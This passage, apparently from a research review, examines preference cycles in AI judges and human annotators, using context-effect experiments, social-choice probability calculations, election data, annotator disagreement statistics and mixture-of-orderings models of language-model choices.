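|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7%, 75.0% | 68.0%, 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0%, 71.3% | 64.0%, 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3%, 74.0% | 73.2%, 81.0% |

Agreement here is the average share of judges who gave the majority verdict. The increases were statistically significant for the AI judges but not for people. Random guessing between the two responses would produce average agreement of 75% among three people and about 69% among five AI judges, or less if some declared ties. Agreement without context was therefore not far above chance.

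The context also changed which model the AI judges preferred. They preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39% without the context, but GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it, although neither model's responses had changed. People preferred Gemini in both cases.

These results cover only agreement and verdicts. Each model faced a single opponent, so the data contain no triads. Comparing all six models with one another, with and without the context, would test whether the context removes cycles. There is some reason to expect that it would, because a judge might count how many of the user's stated needs each response meets, which gives each response a single score.

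Newer models also change their choices when the user's situation changes. Lu and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the same request and the same four replies in two situations. The user had a known preference that should have guided the answer in only one of them. Across 1,227 pairs of situations, seven models chose the reply that followed the preference 51 to 65 percentage points more often in the situation where the preference applied. The gap fell to nearly zero when the researchers left out the situations, because the two versions were then identical.

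Even so, the best model chose suitable replies in both situations only 66% of the time. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar weakness in older models. The researchers built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which changing the stated context reverses which of two responses is better, and the models they tested sometimes failed to take full account of the context. So a developer who adds a missing fact can't assume that an AI judge will use it in every comparison.

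### Making the criteria clearer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on cycles in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They had two Llama 3 models compare UltraFeedback responses, either overall or only on how well they followed instructions. They counted a violation when a model preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. When the models judged only instruction-following, the violation rate fell from 10.8% to 8.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 7.6% to 6.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

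That is a reduction of about a fifth for both judges, so most of the violations remained. The reduction fits the idea that "overall" quality leaves more room for shifting standards, but the responses may also have differed more clearly in how well they followed instructions, which would reduce random error. The counts may also include ties between A and C, and Tripathi and colleagues give no margins of error.

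A related test is closer to the mechanism in the coffee example. Tripathi and colleagues showed the judges three responses at once, then replaced one and checked whether the preference between the other two had reversed. When the replaced response came last, the preference reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When it came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. All four rates were lower when the criterion was instruction following. The third response may therefore affect how a judge compares the other two, although some of these reversals could be random error.

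*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* links intransitive judgements of search results to queries for which a document can be relevant in several valid ways. But naming the criteria isn't always enough to reduce cycles. Xu and colleagues' checklist left the number unchanged.

Pan and colleagues tested whether AI judges follow a rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. They told six open-weight models which of two responses was better on each of five pass-or-fail criteria. The rule was to choose a response only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and it explicitly banned majority voting. The models handled every pair without a conflict correctly, but they wrongly picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs with a conflict.

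Many of these choices depended on the order of the responses. The other 577 all went to the response that won on more criteria. The same rule would have produced cycles among May's students, but it can't with pass-or-fail criteria, because the response that wins on more criteria always passes more in total, and ranking responses by a single total can't produce a cycle. Counting criteria can produce a cycle only if the criteria have at least three levels, such as best, middle and worst.

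Reasoning models followed the rule much more reliably. Without instructions on how to resolve conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgements of conflicting responses, 119 times without stating the trade-off it had made. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. The two sets of instructions also required different output formats, which may account for part of the change.

A judge who applies this rule correctly can't produce a preference cycle, but only because the judge withholds a verdict whenever the criteria conflict. Even if the criteria conflict on A versus B and on B versus C, A can still be better than C on every criterion. A measure that treats withheld verdicts as ties would count this as a violation of transitivity. A developer who needs more comparisons to have a winner could instead specify exact weights for the criteria, so that each response gets a single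 total score.

Neither solution settles what each criterion means. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of real responses on which four human raters had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgements. In all 16, it had seen no conflict between the criteria and had applied the rule correctly to that assessment. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes borrowing from law by rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the model how to interpret them. It reports early signs that both make judgements more consistent, but this doesn't show that they reduce cycles.

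### Why asking again may not help

If the annotator thinks of blood pressure whenever she sees A next to C, she will form the same cycle every time she repeats the comparisons, regardless of the order of the responses. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will make equally stable choices, and they will be transitive, but as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, they may not measure what the developer intended.

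*Can LLMs Rank?* gives an extreme example of a method that always returns the same overall ranking even though its pairwise choices contain cycles. It also tests how three small models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs on all four datasets, but it had the highest rate of cycles on three of them. Each ranking combined many comparisons, and the runs used different random samples of pairs, so the stable rankings don't show that Qwen repeated its individual verdicts.

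To test whether ambiguity caused a stable cycle, a researcher could add the missing fact to the prompt and have the judge compare the same three pairs again. In the coffee example, the choices should follow one ranking if the prompt says the user is healthy and the reverse if it says the user has high blood pressure. A cycle caused by a threshold for length should remain in both versions. The researcher would also need a version with an irrelevant fact, such as the user's home town, because any change to the prompt might alter a close decision.

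Judges could also state which user or trade-off they had in mind. On the real responses, when the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol picked 36 winners despite seeing a conflict and stated a trade-off for 29 of them. A change in the stated assumptions between comparisons in a cycle would point to ambiguity, though a judge's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice.

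## Disagreement between annotators

When annotators rank responses differently, their majority votes may form a Condorcet cycle. A dataset with one label per pair can contain cycles even when the majority votes form none. Annotators disagree on a large share of pairs, but nobody appears to have shown that majority votes on model responses form cycles beyond what sampling error would produce.

### Why disagreement is not enough

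The cycle formed by Ana, Ben and Cleo can also occur in a larger group. Suppose 300 annotators divide equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 200 votes to 100. Hiring more annotators from the same population wouldn't break the cycle, because the population's majority preferences are cyclic.

A Condorcet cycle can occur only if annotators hold at least three different rankings. If they all share one ranking, the majority preference matches it. If they are split between two, the larger group wins every pair on which the rankings differ, so the majority preference matches that group's ranking.

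However, the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to whether there is a cycle. Suppose 200 of the 300 annotators rank the responses ABC and the other 100 rank them CBA. Every pair again splits 200 to 100, so any measure of agreement calculated pair by pair is the same as before, but the majority preferences now form the ranking ABC instead of a cycle.

### One label per pair

Suppose a developer sends each pair to one annotator, picked at random from the three equal groups. Each choice around the loop then has a 2/3 chance of following the majority, and the labels form a cycle if all three follow it or all three go against it:

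P(cycle) = (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3

If one annotator labels all three pairs, the chance of a cycle is zero. The same population can therefore produce cycles in a third of triads or in none, depending on how the developer assigns pairs to annotators.

One label per pair also produces cycles where the majorities have none:

| Population | Majority on each pair | Majority cycle | Cyclic triads with one random annotator per pair |
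|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups with ABC, BCA and CAB | 2 to 1 | Yes | 33% |
| Two thirds with ABC, one third with CBA | 2 to 1 | No | 22% |
| All six rankings equally common | Tied | No | 25% |
| Half with ABC, half with BAC | A and B tied, C loses to both | No | 0% |
| Everyone with ABC | Unanimous | No | 0% |

A general formula covers all of these cases. Let d be the chance that two randomly chosen annotators disagree on a pair, averaged over the three pairs, and let S be P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A). Then

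P(cycle) = 3d/4 − (S − 1)(2 − S)/2

When every annotator has a ranking, S lies between 1 and 2, so the second term can only reduce the rate. The share of cyclic triads is therefore at most three quarters of the disagreement rate. It can be zero, as in the population where everyone puts C last and disagrees only about A and B. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI judge that switched between orderings, as Chawla and colleagues propose.

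### When every ranking is equally likely

Social choice theorists often calculate how common majority cycles would be under "impartial culture", the assumption that each voter is independently equally likely to have any of the possible rankings.

With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. The majorities form a cycle only if the voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB between them, or the opposite loop, ACB, CBA and BAC. Each set can be divided among the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations (1/18, or 5.6%) give a cycle.

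The probability rises with the number of voters, towards

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

If the majority results for three pairs were independent coin flips, they would form a cycle 25% of the time. The rate is lower when the same people vote on all three pairs, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C can't also prefer C to A. If a developer recruits a new panel for every pair, the results are independent, and under impartial culture the rate would be 25% however large the panels were.

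In this model, the wider population has no majority cycle because every pair is tied. The cycles come from which voters are sampled. A majority cycle in a panel of three or five annotators is therefore weak evidence of a cycle among annotators in general.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) examined how often majority preferences would form a cycle in the population itself. They picked the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses at random instead of making them equal, and about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle.

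### As the number of responses grows

Their main result on cycles concerns prompts with many responses. If at least three annotators draw their rankings independently under impartial culture, the chance that some Condorcet cycle exists among n responses is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

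With three annotators, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. If the responses are divided into separate groups of three, each annotator's rankings of different groups are independent, so each group has its own 1/18 chance of a cycle. Thirty responses make ten groups, and the chance that at least one is cyclic is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 responses it is 99.7%. The true figures are higher because this calculation ignores triads that mix responses from different groups.

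Impartial culture assumes that annotators are as likely to prefer a terrible response as a superb one, so Liu, Long and colleagues also proved the result for the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. In this model, an annotator ranks responses by drawing them one at a time, and each remaining response's chance of being drawn next is proportional to its weight. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, an annotator prefers A to B two thirds of the time and A to C 80% of the time. Three annotators then form a majority cycle in about 2.5% of cases, compared with 5.6% when the weights are equal. As long as all the weights stay within fixed limits, every triad has some minimum chance of a cycle, so with enough triads at least one cycle is nearly certain.

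The fixed limits are plausible for language models, whose responses to a prompt are often similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same query was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses to different queries. Sampling more responses will therefore mostly add close competitors.

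The independence assumption is harder to defend. In both models, an annotator's ranking of A, B and C does not help predict how she will rank D, E and F, but real tastes carry over from one response to the next. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and each annotator prefers whichever response is closer to her ideal length. For any two responses, the annotators divide at the midpoint between the two lengths, and the side that includes the median annotator has the majority. With an odd number of annotators, the majority therefore agrees with the median annotator on every pair. Her ranking is transitive, so this population cannot produce a Condorcet cycle with any number of responses, although its members may disagree about nearly every pair.

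If annotators care about two or more qualities, cycles become possible again, but correlated tastes still make them rarer. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters who prefer options close to their own position in a space of several dimensions. One option beat every other in 98% of cases with three options and 59% of cases with 50. Under impartial culture, that share falls to about two thirds with only seven options.

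So more responses do mean more cycles, as the theorem states, but we can infer little from it about how common cycles are in preference data, where a prompt rarely has more than a handful of responses. There can also be a best response among 300 that contain a cycle, since the cycle may involve only poor ones. Liu, Long and colleagues showed that the chance of having a response that beats all the others falls much more slowly than the chance of having no cycles. With three annotators, it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses only halve it. This affects the Nash-based training methods discussed later.

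### Majority cycles among voters

Elections are the best-studied test of how often real majorities form cycles. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,700 respondents each. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The researchers used these ratings to work out each person's ranking, and then which option the majority preferred in each pair.

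Of 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates, five (0.06%) were cyclic. Impartial culture, which assumes that every ranking is equally likely, would have produced about 710. Only one election, Peru's presidential election of 2011, had no overall winner because of a cycle, and weighting the sample to correct for under-represented voters removed that cycle.

They also checked whether sampling error could be hiding cycles, by redrawing each sample 10,000 times. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no redrawn sample had a cycle at the top. Cycles stayed rare even when results were close. Among 938 Dutch respondents in 2017, the liberal party D66 led the conservative VVD by 15 people, and the VVD led the Greens by 8. Reversing both results would have made a cycle. But only about 5% of respondents ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 third, the only ranking that helps reverse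 both results. Extra respondents with any other ranking help reverse at most one, and many make a reversal less likely.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the absence of cycles to ideology. Voters rate parties lower the further those parties are from their own position, and few rank the party in the middle last. Ideology can prevent cycles even when voters don't agree on a single left–right scale. In about half of the elections, describing the ratings required three underlying dimensions.

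Actual ballots give similar results. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found that 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections had a candidate who beat every rival head-to-head. The two American exceptions were cycles, each with at least one very narrow margin. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 votes, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Resnick beat Manigo by 557.

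Annotation panels may be more like small online polls, where cycles are more common. Only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free voting website had an overall winner. Those that did averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the others will have had ties at the top, which are common in small groups. But cycles appeared in 17% of the site's non-political polls with at least 10 votes. Among polls with at least 100 votes, the rate was 2.1%.

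How often cycles occur depends on what is being ranked as well as on the size of the group. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined a large collection of rankings that includes sports results as well as votes. In 86% of cases one option beat all the others, and in another 8% some option lost to none but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to another, which requires a cycle. For rankings of cities, that last figure was 35%. It is not known whether judgements of model responses are more like votes for parties or rankings of cities.

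### How much annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for two preference datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone had chosen a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

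Weighted kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. It was 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, partly because its developers kept only the three annotations that agreed most on each pair and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. This filtering removes careless work, but also much of the disagreement that could produce a Condorcet cycle.

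Agreement between annotators can be close to chance on questions of taste. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two annotators agreed only 56% of the time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts such as "Write a metaphor about time". Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their labels were split almost evenly among all the available answers.

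For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. The two students chose opposite responses on 19% of pairs. On another 22%, one had a preference and the other didn't. If a forced choice had turned half of those into disagreements, the students would have disagreed on about 30% of pairs. Three quarters of that is a little over 22%, so having a different student label each pair could have made up to 22% of triads cyclic, even if the majority preferences had no cycles.

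### What they disagree about

Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of diverging pairs by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
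| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects differences between people rather than mistakes, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt contribute in more than 75% of cases. Even errors in a response can divide careful annotators, because some miss them and others consider them minor.

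But annotators with a sensible reason for each choice might still choose differently the next time. Dsouza and Kovatchev had each student judge the same pairs twice, once by choosing between the responses and once by rating each response separately. The two methods gave opposite winners on 12% of pairs, while two different students chose opposite responses on 19%. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from unstable judgements or the task format. The pairs that divided students most also changed with the format, with an overlap of only 0.25 between the two sets, where 1 would mean identical sets.

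The most common cause of disagreement in the table is one of the least likely to produce a Condorcet cycle by itself. If annotators differ only in how long they want a response to be, the majority ranking matches the median annotator's. The same is true of technical level if each annotator has an ideal level and likes responses less the further they are from it. Disagreement caused by missed errors is mostly noise around a shared ranking, which can produce a majority cycle in a small panel but not in a large one.

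Combinations of causes are a more promising explanation for cycles. For example, the three earlier responses, each best on accuracy, formatting or tone, would produce a majority cycle if a different third of the annotators judged by each quality. The table of causes can't show how often this happens, because it describes pairs one at a time. Two datasets could have identical shares for every cause even if only one contained majority cycles.

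### What would show a majority cycle

No dataset of judgements on model responses appears to have passed the kind of test that Barbaro and Kurella applied to elections. Liu, Long and colleagues cite a study of elections rather than annotators as evidence that real preferences can be cyclic. Published measurements of disagreement mostly cover individual pairs of responses.

To find a majority cycle caused by disagreement, a researcher would need the same annotators to judge all three pairs of a triad, with a record of who gave each label. If different panels judged different pairs, the cycle could come from differences between the panels. The labels also have to show that most of the annotators have transitive preferences individually, because if every annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the majority has the same cycle without any disagreement.

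Distinguishing a cycle caused by disagreement between annotators from one caused by chance requires a large panel. Suppose a researcher requires each of the three majorities to be statistically significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 25 annotators labeling every pair, far more than in most datasets, each majority needs at least 18 votes, for a total of 54. But an annotator with a transitive ranking can supply at most two of the three votes that form the cycle, so 25 of them can supply at most 50, and the three majorities cannot all pass the test.

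With 100 annotators, each majority needs 59 votes. If the population consists of the three equal groups, all three majorities would reach that threshold nearly nine times out of ten. Detecting a weaker cycle takes far more annotators. If each majority in the population is only 55%, the researcher needs about 1,000 annotators for an 80% chance of detection.

Smaller panels could still show that a dataset contains real majority cycles, but not which of the observed cycles are real. The researcher would collect many triads and compare the number of majority cycles with how many the best-fitting transitive population would produce by chance, as Tversky did for his students' choices between applicants. Having some annotators repeat their comparisons would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

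A cheaper first check for cycles could use ratings. Jiang, Chai and colleagues also collected ratings for 15 responses to each of 50 prompts, with 25 ratings from 1 to 5 per response. If the same people rated all the responses to a prompt, a researcher could turn each person's ratings into a ranking and count the majority cycles among the 455 triads per prompt. The rankings would contain many ties, since 15 responses share five scores, and the researcher would need to resample the annotators many times, as Barbaro and Kurella did with voters, to see which cycles persist.

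## Several orderings inside one AI judge

A single AI judge might produce cycles for the same reason a group of annotators does. Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's choices come from several latent orderings, each transitive, and that different answers follow different orderings. Their results are strong evidence against a single ranking with simple random error, but the case for several orderings is weaker.

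Developers train language models first on text by millions of people with incompatible values, then on feedback from annotators who may apply different standards. Chawla and colleagues call the result a "parliament of thoughts". They claim that the model's choices look as if they came from several orderings, but leave open what happens inside the model.

### The experiment

The study tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars.

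Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. Each model chose one item from every pair under four wordings and in both orders, and answered each version more than once. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. Each option had a random letter as its label, so a bias toward the letter A would not favour any particular item.

### Testing for a single ordering

The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. It first orders the items by their average win rate against all the others. For every three items, with A above B above C in that order, it then calculates

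deficit = the larger of P(A beats B) and P(B beats C), minus P(A beats C)

and counts a negative result as zero. If the three rates are 70%, 60% and 55%, the deficit is 0.15. The test statistic is the average over all 19,600 triads.

Some deficit will appear by chance, because each rate comes from a limited number of answers. To find out how much, Chawla and colleagues simulated a judge with one ordering and independent noise. They fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a chance of winning. The curve could have any shape, as long as a wider gap never lowered the chance and equal items each won half the time. They then drew 1,000 artificial datasets from the curve, with as many comparisons per pair as the real data, and calculated the deficit for each.

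The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. In one triad, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These three choices form a preference cycle, though many of the other violations need not be cycles.

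Mixing wordings or presentation orders could create such violations, so the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The deficit was still larger than expected in all 27 model-task pairs they list. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas.

Keeping the presentation order fixed still leaves position bias in place. Suppose a judge's log-odds favour A over B by 1.5, B over C by 0.5 and A over C by 2, and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds for whichever item comes first. If A always comes second and B comes before C, the judge picks A over B 62% of the time, B over C 82% and A over C 73%. Strong transitivity requires at least 82% for the last pair, so the judge fails the test even though it has a single preference ordering. Averaging the two presentation orders, as the pooled data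 do, removes the problem. A constant position bias therefore can't explain the pooled result, and differences between wordings can't explain the result within one wording.

### Counting the orderings

The mixture model extends Bradley–Terry by giving each item one score per ordering:

P(A beats B) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))]

Here πₖ is the share of answers that follow ordering k, rₖ(A) is A's score in that ordering, and αₖ is the chance that the model chooses between the two options with equal probability instead of using the scores. Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings, and included αₖ because models sometimes refuse hard dilemmas or state that they are picking at random.

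Some orderings may have tiny weights, so the researchers report an effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ)

Two equally common orderings give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

| Judge | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
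| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The asterisks mark four fits that converged poorly, so their values are unreliable. Values close to 5 are also doubtful, because 5 was the maximum the researchers allowed. In simulations with known orderings, the method was less accurate with five orderings than with fewer.

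The human figure of 2.57 comes from three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common one favors saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second favors saving doctors and executives instead. The votes come from many people, so the mixture may reflect disagreement between people who each have a single ordering. Gemma 4 31B had one ordering, which resembled the most common human one (a rank correlation of 0.68). The orderings of its predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, resembled neither of the two main human ones.

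The researchers checked whether the extra orderings were more than a by-product of a flexible model. They hid all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden win rates. They did this five times, so each pair was hidden once. The mixture predicted as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

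Prediction gains on jokes and cities were small or absent. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to fits that are close to a single ordering, but their estimates of the number of orderings are well above 1 for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities. The prediction test provides little evidence for the additional orderings on those two tasks.

### Competing values and confused facts

Chawla and colleagues interpret the orderings differently depending on the task. On moral dilemmas, an ordering can represent a coherent set of values, such as protecting the vulnerable. When the task is ranking cities by population, only one order is correct, so the extra orderings must reflect confusion, which they found was concentrated on particular items.

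The paper's main example is Denver, the 19th largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third of the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the most heavily weighted ordering. Strong transitivity failed in 13.8% of triads that included Denver, compared with 5.7% overall. An appendix gives an overall rate of 42% for this model, so the figures may depend on how large a shortfall counts as a failure.

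A simplified version shows how one misplaced city can cause cycles. Suppose Denver is third in 41% of answers and 41st in the other 59%, while every other city keeps its place. The model always picks the 10th city over the 30th, but picks Denver over either of them 41% of the time. Its majority choices are transitive, with Denver last. But if a researcher collects only one answer per pair, there is a 24% chance (0.59 × 0.41) that the 30th city beats Denver and Denver beats the 10th, which completes a cycle.

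A single odd comparison can also create many cycles, so a high count of cycles may come from very few mistakes. Regenwetter and colleagues describe 102 items in a perfect order except for one reversed pair. If the reversed items are the top and bottom ones, the data contain 100 cyclic triads, one for each item in between. If they are only two places apart, the data contain only one.

### Where several orderings fall short

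Nine of the 28 fits gave one ordering, or very nearly one, although the same models and tasks had failed the test for a single ordering. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had 1.00 effective orderings, despite having the largest excess deficit outside the moral dilemmas, 0.077. Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas also had one ordering, with an excess of 0.033. A single Bradley–Terry ordering can't violate strong transitivity, so something other than a mixture of orderings must explain the violations in these cases.

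Strong transitivity could fail without any rival ordering if the amount of noise differs between items. The simulated judge has the same amount of noise for every item, but a model may know New York's population well and have only a vague idea of Denver's, so its estimates for Denver could vary widely around one central value. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. They also have no independent evidence of what the orderings represent, and suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

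Another possibility is that some pairs are harder to compare. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, contrasts two sets of choice rates. In the first, a person picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 60%. A single ordering can explain these rates if A and C are hard to compare. No mixture of orderings can, because the rates around the loop (90%, 90% and 40% for C over A) add up to 2.2, above the limit of 2. In the second set, the rates for the same choices are two thirds, two thirds and one third, like those of the adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place. These rates fit a mixture but no single ordering.

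Si applied this distinction to people choosing snacks. They picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61%, which means they picked fruit snacks over KitKat 39% of the time. These rates violate strong transitivity but stay within the limit, since 84%, 58% and 39% add up to 1.81. Differences in taste can explain them, for instance if many people always choose fruit snacks and the rest mostly prefer KitKat. In this experiment and one on judging images, differences between people explained the violations better than the difficulty of the comparisons did. The same check would work for language models. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues' formula can describe, including those with coin tosses, stays within the limit, so a model that clearly exceeded it would contradict their explanation.

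### A stricter test on moral principles

Wasson and colleagues ran such a check on their five models' choices between moral violations. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways. For each of the 60 sets of choices, they calculated whether any weighting of those rankings would reproduce all 21 of the model's choice probabilities.

It did in only 13 of the 60 sets (22%), and in none of the 24 that contained a cycle. Only eight of the 36 sets without a cycle had every choice at 90% or above.

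This is the most direct evidence against the mixture explanation of cycles, although the test is strict. A set fails if even one triad exceeds the limit, and that triad need not be the one with the cycle. The results are pass or fail, so they don't show how far a failing set exceeded the limit. Position bias could also have caused some of the failures.

Wasson and colleagues got a different result when they averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. The averaged choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 separate sets did. Averaging can't have the opposite effect, because the average of several mixtures is always another mixture. Chawla and colleagues tested for a single ordering within each wording and order, but estimated their mixtures from the pooled answers. Some of the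 orderings they found may therefore belong to different wordings, with the model following only one at a time.

An earlier experiment found few violations of either kind. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober had ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choose between gambles, including Tversky's (*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, 2025). They compared two models of transitive choice, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with a model that allowed any pattern of choices. Across 600 comparisons, they found substantial evidence of intransitive choice only 11 times, always in versions tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. Tuning might be a source of conflicting standards, but an untuned model that chooses nearly at random would also pass both tests.

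### Prices that don't add up

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested a different kind of consistency. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a traveller's or renter's priorities. They then asked for the most that person would pay for an item, in dollars, and the price change, also in dollars, that would make one offer as attractive as another.

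If a model's answers imply that someone would pay up to $500 for one hotel room and $300 for another, and both cost $250, the second room would need a $200 price cut to be as attractive as the first. If the model's direct answer for the size of that cut is $120, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers. Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers to each question and looked for the dollar values that best fit all the averages.

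The researchers divided the questions into nine groups, one for each description. Five models failed in all nine groups and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of typical prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, a model clearly favoured one offer when asked one kind of question and a different offer when asked the other.

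Most of these failures are not cycles. The closest thing to a test for cycles compared a model's direct answer for two offers with the sum of its answers along a path through a third. The two results differed in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, but seldom favoured different offers.

A mixture of stable values can't explain the results either. Suppose that half of a model's answers value a room at $600 and half at $400. Its average value for the room is $500, and its average answers to every other question will fit that figure. The averages will fit a single set of values however many sets the model switches between, provided that it uses them in the same proportions for every question. The wording or the items must therefore affect the values themselves or how often the model uses each set. Annotators' standards can also change in this way, depending on which two responses they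 are comparing. If the proportions can change from pair to pair, a mixture can reproduce any choices, so this explanation can be tested only if they stay fixed.

### What applies to AI feedback

None of these experiments used responses to a prompt. Chawla and colleagues needed 50 items, all compared with one another under the same question, to estimate the orderings. A preference dataset usually has only a few responses per prompt, which is too few to identify a mixture. With three responses, any rates within the limit in both directions fit some mixture. The judges in the experiment were also fairly small, and the results for Gemma 4 31B show that a newer model can have a single ordering on three tasks and several on the fourth. Ford and colleagues point out that AI feedback also compresses different judgements into one score, but they did not test this.

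The same mechanism could easily occur in an AI judge, which might favour accuracy in some answers and brevity in others. If the judge answers only once per pair, its labels could form cycles as often as in the Denver example. Collecting several answers per pair and keeping the most common one would remove those cycles.

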